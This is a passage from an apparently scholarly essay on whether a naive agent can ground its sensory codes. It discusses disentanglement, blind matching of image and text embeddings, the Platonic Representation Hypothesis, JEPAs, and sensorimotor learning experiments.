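Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to modern networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor, such as the colour of an object, changes only one part of the code. They proved that for any two or more independent factors z, infinitely many reversible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though changing a single factor almost always changes every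 component of f(z).

For example, a scene might vary in two independent factors, the brightness of a lamp and the distance of a ball, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can recode the scene by converting each value to the corresponding point on a bell curve, rotating the pair by 45 degrees and converting it back. The scene (0.5, 0.9) then becomes (0.18, 0.82). If the lamp brightens to 0.9 and the ball stays where it is, both numbers in the new code change, giving (0.50, 0.97). The new numbers are still independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, so a learner that receives only images cannot tell which pair of numbers produced them.

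This has the same form and limitation as Choe and colleagues' argument about two brains in the same state. Locatello and colleagues emphasise that the theorem concerns arbitrary worlds. A learner whose inductive bias suits the actual world might still find the right factors.

To test whether existing methods have such a bias, they trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods on seven sets of images, with six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting. The images were mostly simple, such as white shapes on a black background or three-dimensional models of cars. Because the experimenters knew the true factors, they could score how well each model separated them.

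On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random starting point. Because of the starting point, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

An agent without labels would also need a way to recognise a training run that happened to separate the true factors. None of the measures that Locatello and colleagues could calculate without knowing those factors reliably identified such runs, so people who knew the factors had to do it. The researchers also tested whether settings that had worked well before would do better than a randomly chosen model. The chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the images and score were the same as before, but 54.9% of the time when both were different.

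It is less clear how much separating the factors matters to an agent. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models with better-separated factors needed fewer examples to learn a later task. An agent may do well with a code that mixes the factors if its learning procedure can handle the mixing.

### Conditions that make recovery possible

A naive agent receives its inputs in order, and each is usually related to the one before. This sequence provides information that shuffled photographs lack.

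Means and covariances at a single moment could not reveal the sources in the rotated-axes example, but an agent can find the correct axes by comparing successive inputs, even for Gaussian sources. For example, one source might change slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between its values at successive moments, while the other flickers, with a correlation of 0.1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the two mixtures are still uncorrelated at any one moment, but the covariance between one mixture now and the other a moment ago is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. For the true sources, it is zero. If both sources had the same correlation over time, this covariance would also be zero for the mixtures, and the ambiguity would return.

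Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that extend this idea to nonlinear mixtures. In 2017 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved that independent sources can be recovered if each depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. The false solutions fail because the hidden sources must now be independent of one another across every delay as well as at the same moment. The method may still stretch a source's values unevenly, for example by returning the square root of a lamp's brightness, and it cannot determine the sources' order or sign.

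Another approach uses an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity that affects how the sources vary. It can be a class label or the part of a recording that an input comes from. If one source varies more in the morning and another in the evening, knowing the time helps to separate them. The proofs require these changes to be strong enough, and the simplest versions show only that the square of each source can be recovered.

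Interventions may provide a similar clue by changing one cause while leaving others alone. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) studies learners that do not know what each intervention changed. Other researchers assume limits on how causes produce data. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) takes a geometric approach to nonlinear mixtures, *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) starts from independence between mechanisms, and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses a condition called functional orthogonality.

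All these conditions are assumptions about the world, and if one is false, the agent may recover sources that do not exist. But they assume much less than a set of categories would, and several do not require the agent to act. A passive learner could use the time-based methods on a recording kept in time order.

### Where the names come from

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a large network on ten million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. One unit in it responded to faces. Used alone, it distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for calling every picture "not a face". The unit formed without labels, but the researchers found it and connected it to the word "face" by testing the network on 37,000 pictures that people had already sorted into faces and other things.

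The best-known score of DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, depends on labels in much the same way. The network trains on photographs without captions or class names. It learns to give matching codes to different crops of the same photograph and to predict the codes of hidden patches. Siméoni and colleagues then freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet photographs that are each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the network's output values, and it chooses the class with the highest sum.

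The read-out correctly classifies 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images. Two leading networks trained on captioned images, PEcore and SigLIP 2, score 89.3% and 89.1% on the same test. The labels therefore added little to what the features already distinguished. The features separate cats from dogs, but they don't determine which group is called "cat" and which "dog". If somebody swapped these two labels in both the training and validation images, a new read-out would score the same 88.4%.

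Meta supplied the names separately, and only for the largest model, so *CanViT* (2026) had to train its own ImageNet read-outs for five smaller versions. Others have attached different names to the same features. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) froze the largest model and trained a small classifier to label chest X-rays.

DINOv3 is far from a naive agent, and people influenced its categories without naming them. Its designers gave the network each patch's position in the picture and assumed that two crops of a photograph should have similar codes. They selected about 1.7 billion images from a pool of 17 billion Instagram pictures and added others that resembled existing research collections. They also devoted a tenth of the training to ImageNet, without its labels, though people had originally collected its pictures to illustrate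 particular classes.

In a shorter training run, a linear read-out scored 84.8% on ImageNet with unselected Instagram pictures and 87.2% with the final mixture. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species, the scores were 70.1% and 87.0%. Selecting the pictures improved the separation of everyday objects only slightly, but it greatly improved the separation of species. Even the unselected pictures reflected human choices, because people had photographed things they found interesting.

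An algorithm can also use the features to find objects without a labelled read-out. Siméoni and colleagues used an existing algorithm that divides an image into groups of patches with similar codes. On a standard collection of photographs, it located an object correctly in 66.1% of images, compared with 55.6% using features from the previous version, DINOv2. The experimenters needed human annotations to calculate these scores, and they tried several similarity thresholds for each network, but the grouping used no names. A machine can therefore group the patches of a cat without the word "cat", although Laflaquière is right that a person must supply the word.

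### More than a change of code

Dimensionality reduction is "merely a different encoding" in the sense that it does not reveal the names or nature of whatever causes the input. No result on compression or hidden sources shows how an agent could discover that its sensors respond to light, or that a source it has isolated is a lamp. A fixed transformation adds nothing that a learner with unlimited time and computing power could not have extracted from the original input, and it may remove information the agent will need later.

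The phrase is misleading about learned transformations, because they can undo part of the unknown law that connects the world to the sensors. It also leaves out how much learning remains. Suppose the six inputs in the table are berries and category 1 makes an animal ill. An animal that can respond to only one number at a time will never learn from the original pairs which berries to avoid. If it receives the difference between the two numbers instead, it needs to taste only one berry for each of the three possible values.

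When DINOv3's patch codes deteriorated during a long training run, Siméoni and colleagues added a penalty for changing the similarities between patches, but left the codes themselves free to change. If X is the matrix of codes, the penalty depends only on the similarities in XXᵀ. Any rotation of the codes leaves these similarities unchanged, including the rotation that hides the meaning of each axis.

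## Whether relations among codes can show what they stand for

If an agent's codes for cats are closer to its codes for dogs than to its codes for aeroplanes, they stay closer after any rotation. Even replacing every code with an arbitrary name would preserve this pattern, as long as a table of the similarities was kept.

Such a table might be enough to identify what the codes stand for. Someone with an atlas and a list of the distances between ten unnamed cities could probably work out which city is which, because no other assignment of names would fit all 45 distances. Similarly, the pattern the codes form together may fit the world in only one way, even if each code is arbitrary by itself. This is the strongest challenge to premise 5 of *Grounding Perception*, which is that nothing in the mapping indicates to the agent what its code stands for.

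### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception shows us the structure of the physical world and almost nothing else about it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would know hardly anything about the world if we knew only its structure.

Suppose an agent has three codes and knows only that codes 1 and 2 are related and that code 3 is related to neither. It infers that the world contains three things with the same structure. Now take a spoon, a clock and a lemon. We can define a relation that holds between the spoon and the clock and between nothing else, which makes the inference true. It would be true of any three things, because in logic a relation is just a set of pairs, and we can put whichever pairs we like into the set. If R is the relation among the codes and f assigns a different thing to each code, then the relation

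R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) is in R}

has exactly the structure of R. The agent has therefore learned only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

A common reply is that only some relations count. We invented the relation between the spoon and the clock to fit the codes, whereas "looks like" and "is next to" hold or fail regardless of the codes. A claim that two of the three things look alike could be false, so it isn't empty. Newman anticipated this reply and objected that we cannot tell from structure alone which relations are important. Lewis and Goodman later disagreed about much the same problem when they discussed which properties are natural.

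The reply works better for two networks than for an agent and the world. If engineers decide in advance how to measure similarity in each network, nobody can choose a relation afterwards to make the two tables of similarities match, so they may fail to match. An agent that has only its own table would still have to find out which relation in the world the table corresponds to.

### Swapped colours

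Codes can also sometimes be rearranged without changing the relations among them. Imagine a person whose codes for red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square, in that order, so that neighbouring colours are 1 unit apart and opposite colours are 1.41 apart. Swapping the codes for red and green is one of seven rearrangements, out of 23 possible, that leave all six distances unchanged. If a second person had these two codes swapped, we could not tell from that person's judgements of how similar the four colours are. Philosophers have discussed such swaps since John Locke.

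Adding more colours can break the symmetry. If white is added to the table, 0.6 from yellow, 0.9 from blue and 0.8 from both red and green, only swapping red and green leaves the table unchanged. If green is 0.7 from white instead, that swap also changes the table, and every colour has a unique place in it. Human colours are uneven in this way. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue.

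A slight asymmetry helps only if the tables are accurate enough to show it. Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, derive a bound that makes this precise. Let E be how much two people's tables disagree when we match the colours correctly, and let d be how much a wrong swap changes one of the tables. Both are square roots of summed squared differences. The wrong swap can fit as well as the correct matching only if

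d ≤ 2E

In the example, swapping red and green changes two distances by 0.1 each. The table lists each distance twice, once in each direction, so d = √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. The correct matching is safe if E is below 0.1.

Newman's objection applies even to a structure with no symmetries. Each of the five colours has a unique place relative to the others, but five smells or five musical notes could have the same table of distances.

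### Matching pictures to words

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested whether pictures can be matched to words using only the similarities among the pictures and the similarities among the words. They used a vision network to embed photographs that people had sorted into classes, then averaged the embeddings within each class. They did the same with short descriptions of each class, using a language network.

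The method, called blind matching, looks for the best permutation π, which pairs every class of pictures with one class of descriptions:

π* = arg min over π of Σᵢⱼ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j))

X is the table of similarities among the pictures, Y is the table among the descriptions, and l measures how much two entries differ. Suppose there are three groups of pictures, P, Q and R, and the following similarities:

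| Pictures | Similarity | Words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.8 | cat and dog | 0.7 |
| P and R | 0.2 | cat and aeroplane | 0.1 |
| Q and R | 0.3 | dog and aeroplane | 0.2 |

If P is "cat", Q is "dog" and R is "aeroplane", the squared differences add up to 0.03. With "cat" and "dog" swapped, they add up to 0.05, and the other four pairings give at least 0.53. So the aeroplanes are easy to identify, but telling the cats from the dogs depends on dogs being slightly more like aeroplanes than cats are.

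Schnaus and colleagues tried more than 30 vision networks and 27 language networks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which can be matched to their ten words in 3,628,800 ways. A random matching gets 10% of the classes right on average. Matching DINOv2 with one language network gave the right word for 80% of the classes. With another language network, it reached 100% on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes in sharper pictures.

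The search has to find the best permutation, because one that makes the tables agree fairly well can still give most of the pictures the wrong names. On CIFAR-10, a standard approximate method reduced the mismatch between the tables to 0.55, compared with 1.81 for a random permutation and 0.32 for the best one, but it identified only 38% of the classes.

A naive agent would not have photographs that people had sorted into classes. To do without them, the researchers used k-means to group the CIFAR-10 pictures into clusters and matched the cluster centres to the ten class names. The best combination of networks labelled 51.1% of the pictures correctly, and the other five labelled between 26.8% and 45.4%, compared with 10% by chance. People still supplied the ten names and the knowledge that each applied to one group.

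Accuracy declined on larger sets of classes drawn from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 classes each. These tests were also easier than they could have been, because the researchers selected the subsets of classes on which the two tables agreed best, which required knowing the correct matching. For a full set of 100 classes, their search could not guarantee finding the best permutation. They add that some concepts, such as "freedom of speech", hardly appear in pictures.

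Zhao and colleagues improved the result by replacing each similarity score with its rank among all pairs of classes, from least to most similar. Two networks may both represent cats as more like dogs than like lorries but have different similarity scores, and ranking removes that difference. With the same search method, this raised the share of correct matches on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from 15% to 79%. But the vision network in this test was CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and people had again sorted the pictures into classes.

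### Images and captions that nobody has paired

Averages over whole classes hide the differences between individual pictures. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched individual images to individual captions. They took images from one half of a collection and captions from the other, so no caption described any of the images.

Their program sorts a sample of image codes and a sample of caption codes into 30 clusters each, then matches the two sets of clusters blindly. It repeats this 30 times and averages the results to get a rough map between the two spaces. It then assigns a caption to each image, finds the rotation that brings these provisional pairs closest together, and uses the rotation to make a better assignment. It repeats these steps for 100 rounds and keeps the last rotation.

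The researchers scored the result by the share of test captions that lay closer to an image than its true caption did. The average over 21 pairs of networks was 15.4%, where chance is 50%, so about 154 out of 1,000 captions would rank above the right one. For CLIP, the figure is 0.06%, or less than one in 1,000. Schnaus and colleagues describe the match as coarse, but it was good enough to classify 47.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

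Combining several networks makes the match much more reliable. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026), seven vision encoders process the same images and three text encoders process the same captions. A machine can do this without labels, because it can track which image it gave to each encoder. Yin and his co-authors merged the codes on each side and searched for one rotation between the merged spaces. They also fitted the 21 pairs of encoders separately, five times each, and counted a fit as failed if more than 5% of captions ranked above the true one. Of these 105 fits, 68 failed. None failed with the merged codes, and the average error fell from 14.6% to 1.0%.

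Yin and colleagues also found that the quantity the program maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong. So an agent could match its codes wrongly without noticing. Yin and colleagues suggest checking whether maps fitted to other pairs of encoders produce the same matches, which an agent could do without knowing the correct matches.

Two text encoders are easier to match than a text encoder and a vision encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a network that translates the codes of one text encoder into those of another without paired examples. In one test, the correct code was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated code in 99% of cases. Two simpler methods scored 0%. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) does the same kind of translation with linear maps. When Schnaus and colleagues applied vec2vec to images and captions,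 its results were generally close to chance.

### How far networks agree

Blind matching can work only if networks that have never shared data arrange their codes in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared model of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whether they learn from pictures or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

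Their main measure uses captioned pictures. For each picture, it finds the ten pictures most similar to it according to a vision network, and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language network. The score is the fraction of those ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions. With 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, chance gives a score of about 0.01.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.135 for DINOv2 and a language network on this set. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million captioned pictures, the score fell to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but identical arrangements would score 1 however many pictures there were. In a small set, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a large one, its nearest neighbours in the vision network are cars photographed from the same angle,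 while those in the language network are captions about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

Other critics questioned the evidence that agreement grows with the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that longer codes look more alike by chance, and that deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best score from. They shuffled the captions 200 times to see how high each score could get by chance, then adjusted for it. One common measure compares whole tables of similarities. After the adjustment, its correlation with the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge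 on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison changed two things at once, because shared neighbours are a local measure and also depend only on which items are close, not on how close they are. To separate the two, they linked all the items in each network into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything. Agreement about which links belong to the tree also increased with ability, even after the adjustment for chance. The trend weakened for both neighbours and trees when the lengths of the links also had to agree. This may be why ranks worked better than raw similarities in blind matching.

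The trend also depends on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language networks with a version of DINOv3. The correlation between a language network's ability and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.66 on a collection of detailed human-written captions and 0.26 on a collection of short synthetic ones. The best pairs of a vision and a text network scored just above 0.3 on shared neighbours, while two networks of the same kind scored about 0.5.

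These findings fit the results of blind matching, which works well for ten very different classes but less well for a hundred. They support a modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks share broad categories and a rough ranking of how similar those categories are to one another.

### Training pairs that show one scene

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that separately trained networks must agree under certain conditions. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns from pairs of inputs that its designers treat as views of the same thing. It learns to give both inputs in a pair similar codes, and a second requirement keeps the codes of different things spread out.

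Suppose the world consists of a harbour that is foggy on one day in five and clear on the others. A vision network learns from pairs of photographs taken on the same day, and a text network learns from pairs of descriptions written on the same day. Each code is a single number, and the codes must have mean 0 and variance 1. If a network gives matching inputs exactly the same number, it must assign either 2 to fog and −0.5 to clear weather, or −2 to fog and 0.5 to clear weather. The two networks' codes can therefore differ only in sign, even though the networks never see each other's data.

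The theorem covers any number of world states and longer codes. If network m receives the observation gₘ(z) when the world is in state z, its code is

fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘh(z)

where h is the same for every network and Qₘ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The reason is that pictures and text are two ways of writing down the same states. If the training pairs link the same states equally often, both networks are solving the same problem. The proof assumes that every observation determines the state of the world, that training finds the best possible solution, and that this solution is unique apart from rotation. If the two networks' pairs link different states, a second theorem limits how far apart their codes can be.

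The networks still need to find the rotation, and means and covariances cannot determine it, for the same reason they could not fix the axes of whitened data. In the harbour example, both solutions have the same mean and variance, but one has a rare large positive value and the other a rare large negative one. An engineer can line up the rare values to tell whether to reverse the sign, without any paired examples. If fog came on half of all days, both solutions would have the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the engineer would need one photograph paired with its description. For codes with k numbers, Balestriero and LeCun show that k suitable pairs are always enough.

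They call two descriptions of one scene good views and two fragments of one caption bad views. The fragments share the writer's choice of words as well as the scene, so the network wastes part of its code on the wording. Two crops of one photograph share its viewpoint and lighting. Next-token prediction, the standard training task for language models, resembles training on bad views because it links the beginning of a text to its continuation. In networks trained on the same captions, the scene explained 80% of the main part of the code with good views, 66% with bad views and 61% with next-token prediction.

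In a larger experiment, they trained text encoders on descriptions of 940 million web images. They then aligned each encoder with DINOv2 without image-text pairs, using the rotation method of Schnaus and his co-authors. The table shows how often the combined system classified pictures correctly. For ImageNet-100, an answer counted as correct if the right name was among the system's five best guesses.

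| Text encoder | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Good views | 86.0% | 64.4% |
| Bad views, same texts | 78.1% | 46.7% |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model about 70 times larger | 83.4% | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder, trained on image-text pairs | 84.0% | 68.7% |

Encoders trained on bad views did fairly well here, so this test mainly separates next-token prediction from the other two training methods. With a smaller collection of images and captions, only encoders trained on good views did better than chance. One of them ranked the right caption first out of 1,000 for 16.4% of images on average, though this varied a lot between runs.

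These results are evidence against the idea that all new codes are equally uninformative. Three encoders of the same size learned from the same texts, but the relations among their codes differed greatly in how well they revealed which pictures the texts described. Qwen3-8B did much better than the small encoder in the table that also learned by next-token prediction, so scale can partly make up for the training method.

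### Whether shared geometry solves grounding

A system can find the word for a picture without being told which words go with which pictures, but this grounds the codes only if somebody understands the words. Blind matching links a cluster of cat pictures to the code for "cat", which is informative to a reader of English. If the captions were in a script that nobody could read, the same procedure would produce the same links, but they would connect one set of uninterpreted codes to another. Similarly, the distances between the ten unnamed cities identify them only for somebody with an atlas.

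A naive agent has nothing like an atlas to compare its codes with. If its designers gave it a table of word codes linked to useful behaviour, it would have prior knowledge. If it had a camera and a microphone, it could link the two senses without blind matching, because sights and sounds arrive together. It might usefully learn to predict a bark from the picture of a dog, but it would not learn from either signal what the other was about.

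However, the agent may not need to compare its codes with anything, because they may already be about whatever part of the world has the same structure. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, connect shared geometry with the symbol grounding problem and hold that a code carries information about meaning only through its relations to many other codes.

Newman's objection is serious for this view if structure alone must determine what the codes stand for. The codes 2 and −0.5 fit fog that comes on one day in five, but they fit a market held on one day in five just as well. The vision network's code concerns fog because fog changes the photographs. Given that causal link, structure can help explain why one code goes with fog and another with clear weather, but it does not connect the codes to the harbour. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that reference requires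 both such a causal connection and a history that gives the code a function.

Agreement between two networks is also weaker evidence about the world than it looks. Ramidi and Scharp reject the conclusion that shared geometry reveals a fundamental level of reality, because the geometry might instead reflect the methods that produce embeddings, how human brains process information, or the conditions of human life on Earth. People took the photographs and wrote most of the text, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things. A robot with an unfamiliar sensor might sort its surroundings in ways that no collection of human text matches.

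Using good views also requires somebody to know which inputs show the same scene. In the smaller experiments of Balestriero and LeCun, people had grouped the captions by photograph. The large experiment, on web images, used no pairs to align the encoders. But a captioning program wrote two of the three texts about each image, and it encoded the image with CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and texts. Knowledge from paired data had therefore already entered through the captions. When the researchers replaced these captions with paraphrases made from text alone, the text encoder's score for shared neighbours with DINOv2 fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

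In a sequel about what they call Platonic Reasoning, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) asked a language model to imagine the scene behind each text and describe it again. An encoder trained on Wikipedia texts rewritten this way aligned more closely with DINOv2 than language models with up to 284 billion parameters did. The method needs no captioning program, but it relies on a language model that has already learned which descriptions could fit the same scene. The researchers also used a few hundred image-text pairs to choose the best instructions for that model. They prove that a text encoder can match only the part of an image code that text can predict. If an image code records the colour of a cube but no text mentions that colour, more training will not align that part.

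An agent could find some good views without a teacher, because inputs that arrive close together usually show the same scene. In an experiment with 7,000 video clips, Balestriero and LeCun trained image encoders on different frames of the same clip instead of crops of one frame. This raised the score for shared neighbours from 0.059 to 0.067 when the text views were good, and from 0.039 to 0.043 when they were bad. People had written the captions and grouped them by clip, but pairing the images required only knowing which frames came from the same clip. An agent that paired its own successive inputs would have to assume that the world changes slowly, as Laflaquière and Hemion do for their agents.

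Premise 5 is therefore too strong if it means that a code contains no clue to what it stands for. The relations among codes can be enough to pick out the right word from a list of ten, if somebody understands the list. But the premise still holds for an agent that has nothing to compare its codes with.

Good views also have a drawback for a robot. They train an encoder to ignore whatever differs between two pictures of the same scene, including the camera's position. Ignoring the position makes images easier to match with text, because captions don't determine it. But Balestriero and LeCun point out that a system that acts through a camera has to keep track of the camera's position.

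## How movement can give sensory signals a use

*Grounding Perception* builds on sensorimotor contingency theory. According to that theory, an agent most needs to learn the effects of a camera's movement, because they determine what it can do with an input. Good views instead train a network to ignore these effects.

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, introduce their theory with a story about engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster mixes up the connections in the control cable, so the displays stop making sense and the levers no longer do what they used to. The engineers can recover by pressing each lever and watching what changes on the panel. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye rather than the ear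 or the skin. But unlike a naive agent, the engineers already know what cameras and robot arms are, so they only have to work out how the wires are connected.

### Rules that survive a change of code

A sensorimotor contingency is a regularity in how an agent's movements change its sensory input. Some of these regularities come from the sense organ. When the eyes turn, the whole image on the retina shifts and distorts, and when they close, it goes blank. Neither movement affects hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. O'Regan and Noë hold that such differences make seeing unlike hearing. Other regularities come from the object. The image of a coin narrows to an ellipse as the coin tilts, while the image of a ball stays round.

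The theory's best example is a straight line. The three-celled eye described earlier returns 2e + 1, 3 − 4e and e² for brightness e. Suppose its cells lie in a row from left to right, and it faces a vertical edge with black on the left and white on the right. If the first two cells face black and the third faces white, the input is (1, 3, 1). The input stays the same when the eye moves up or down, but changes to (1, −1, 1) when the eye moves one cell to the right, because the second cell then faces white.

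In front of an even grey surface, the input stays (2, 1, 0.25) wherever the eye moves. The agent can discover this without knowing the three rules.

This works in any code. If two motor states m₁ and m₂ produce the same input, they still do so after any fixed pre-processing step T:

if φ_E(m₁) = φ_E(m₂), then T(φ_E(m₁)) = T(φ_E(m₂))

O'Regan and Noë make the same point about the brain. Even with a scrambled optic nerve, moving the eye along a line would not change the pattern of activity in the cortex. But pre-processing can add false regularities. If T passes on only the first cell's number, the input in front of the edge stays 1 when the eye moves right, so for that movement the edge looks like an even surface.

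*Grounding Perception* adds the example of a circle, which leaves the input unchanged when the sensor rotates about the circle's centre. According to a footnote, such invariances only partly describe lines and circles. A set of parallel stripes, for instance, passes the same test as a single line. To tell them apart, an agent also has to learn what happens when it moves across them.

O'Regan and Noë require the agent to be able to use these regularities, an ability they call mastery. They compare perception to a missile following an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the target's image shifts to the right, and the guidance system has to respond correctly. A broken guidance system may still receive every image but fail to use any of them properly. They add that the same system would need different responses if somebody turned it into a fairground ride, so mastery depends on what the system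 is for. This is a problem for a naive agent, which has no purpose until its designers give it one.

### An eye that learns to follow lines

Choe and colleagues gave their agent the goal of keeping its internal state unchanged while it moves. That state is only the number of the striped template that best fits the patch of image in view.

For images of intersecting straight lines, the agent has four templates, tilted at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. It can move its gaze in eight directions, two for each template. A table R(s, a) holds a score for every combination of a state s and a direction a, and the scores for each state add up to 1. The agent repeats the following steps:

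1. It multiplies the patch by each template, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. This gives a list r of four filter responses, which it scales to length 1. The strongest response determines s.
2. It picks a direction a at random. If a has the highest score for s, the agent moves that way. If not, it moves with a probability proportional to R(s, a), or else picks again.
3. Its gaze moves 7 pixels, and it calculates the new responses r′. The reward is the dot product of the old and new responses, ρ = r · r′.
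4. It adds 0.002ρ to R(s, a), then rescales the scores for s so that they add up to 1 again.

The reward is 1 if the pattern of responses stays the same and −1 if it reverses. Because the agent has to move at every step, it cannot earn a reward by staying still. Suppose all eight scores for a state are 0.125, and the agent moves along a line and earns a reward of 1. The score for that direction rises to 0.127, and rescaling then reduces it to 0.1267 and the others to 0.1248. Each step changes the table only slightly, so the agent needs a great many steps.

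Choe and colleagues ran the agent for 200,000 steps. The average reward levelled off after about 10,000 steps, but the table kept improving until about 180,000. By then, each state's two highest scores were for moving in either direction along the corresponding line. The agent's gaze, which had wandered at random at first, now followed the lines in long, straight runs.

They then trained the agent separately on four photographs, of flowers, ducks, a plant and an oleander, with eight templates and 16 directions. The tables had the same pattern but contained some errors, and the average reward was lower because edges in photographs are shorter and often curved. Finally, they ran the program on a motorised pan-and-tilt webcam facing a house plant in an office where nothing moved. The program also learned to move the camera mostly along the edges in view.

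After learning, an agent in the state that goes with diagonal lines moves its gaze diagonally. Choe and colleagues hold that this movement is the state's meaning because it has the same direction as the line. They add that the agent doesn't need to know anything about the movement as long as it can perform it. The state now has a use it lacked before, but only an observer can see that the line and the movement share a direction, and the agent can do nothing with its states except follow lines.

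The result also depended heavily on the designers, who supplied templates that already responded to lines, a set of movements that exactly matched the templates, and the reward. The length of each movement matters too. If it is too short, almost every direction leaves the input unchanged, and if it is too long, the gaze overshoots the edge. In a preliminary version, the agent learned its templates and its table together. The templates became striped, but part of the table remained weak.

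Choe and colleagues do not expect the method to work for every sense. A movement can be diagonal, like a line, but it has no color or smell.

### Finding edges without a reward

Laflaquière objects that Choe's approach relies on a hand-designed reward. Laflaquière's own simulated eye, which has 25 cells, instead makes 1,000 small random movements in front of each visual feature and records how each movement changes the input. It returns to its starting point after every movement.

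A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives the number of independent ways in which movement changes the input. The number is zero for an even surface, one for an edge and two for something like a corner. Suppose that brightness rises by 0.1 for every unit of distance to the right, and take the first two cells of the three-celled eye. A movement of x units to the right and y units up changes their readings by

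(0.2x, −0.4x)

Every possible change is a multiple of (1, −2), so there is only one kind. Moving up or down has no effect because y does not appear. The agent can discover both facts without knowing either cell's rule.

Laflaquière tested 2,000 smooth gradients with cells that responded linearly to brightness, and 2,000 sharper edges with cells that responded nonlinearly. The sharper edges needed a more complicated method. In both tests the agent found the direction of movement that left its input unchanged, and could also rank the features by how even they were. This is a simple kind of abstraction, because it groups edges at the same angle whatever their brightness.

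All the features varied in only one direction, so the experiments did not test whether the agent could tell an edge from a corner. Laflaquière also assumed that readings were free of noise and that each motor moved the eye in a straight line.

### A wall, three objects and a visual field

The simulations in *Grounding Perception* search for any change that the agent can predict, not only for inputs that stay the same. They represent the agent's experience as a network that links each state to the states that tend to follow it. The agent can move around within one part of the network, but it moves to another part only when the world changes. The simulations find these parts with spectral clustering, which divides a network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

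In the simulation with the turning distance sensor and the moving wall, the program first uses k-means to sort combinations of motor and sensor readings into 430 clusters. It then counts how often each cluster follows every other cluster and applies spectral clustering to the table of counts. This produces 15 groups, which match the wall's positions.

A smaller version shows why the method works. Suppose that the wall has two positions, A and B, and that the sensor has three angles, which the agent chooses between at random. That makes six states. If the wall switches position on one step in 20, the probabilities are as follows:

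| From a state with the wall at A | Probability |
|---|---|
| To each of the three states with the wall at A | 0.95 / 3 ≈ 0.317 |
| To each of the three states with the wall at B | 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017 |

The two groups are easy to see. But if the wall is equally likely to be at A or B on every step, each state follows each other state with a probability of 1/6, and there are no groups to find. The method therefore needs a world that changes less often than the agent moves. The paper acknowledges this and regards it as a natural limit, since a naive agent could hardly learn what its own actions do if everything else kept changing at random.

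The designers also supplied the number of clusters and the distance measure that k-means needs to compare readings. They kept motor readings separate from sensor readings, and the agent needs that separation to recognise that it did not cause the wall's movement. The method has trouble when one combination of angle and distance fits several positions of the wall, because it assigns each cluster to a single group.

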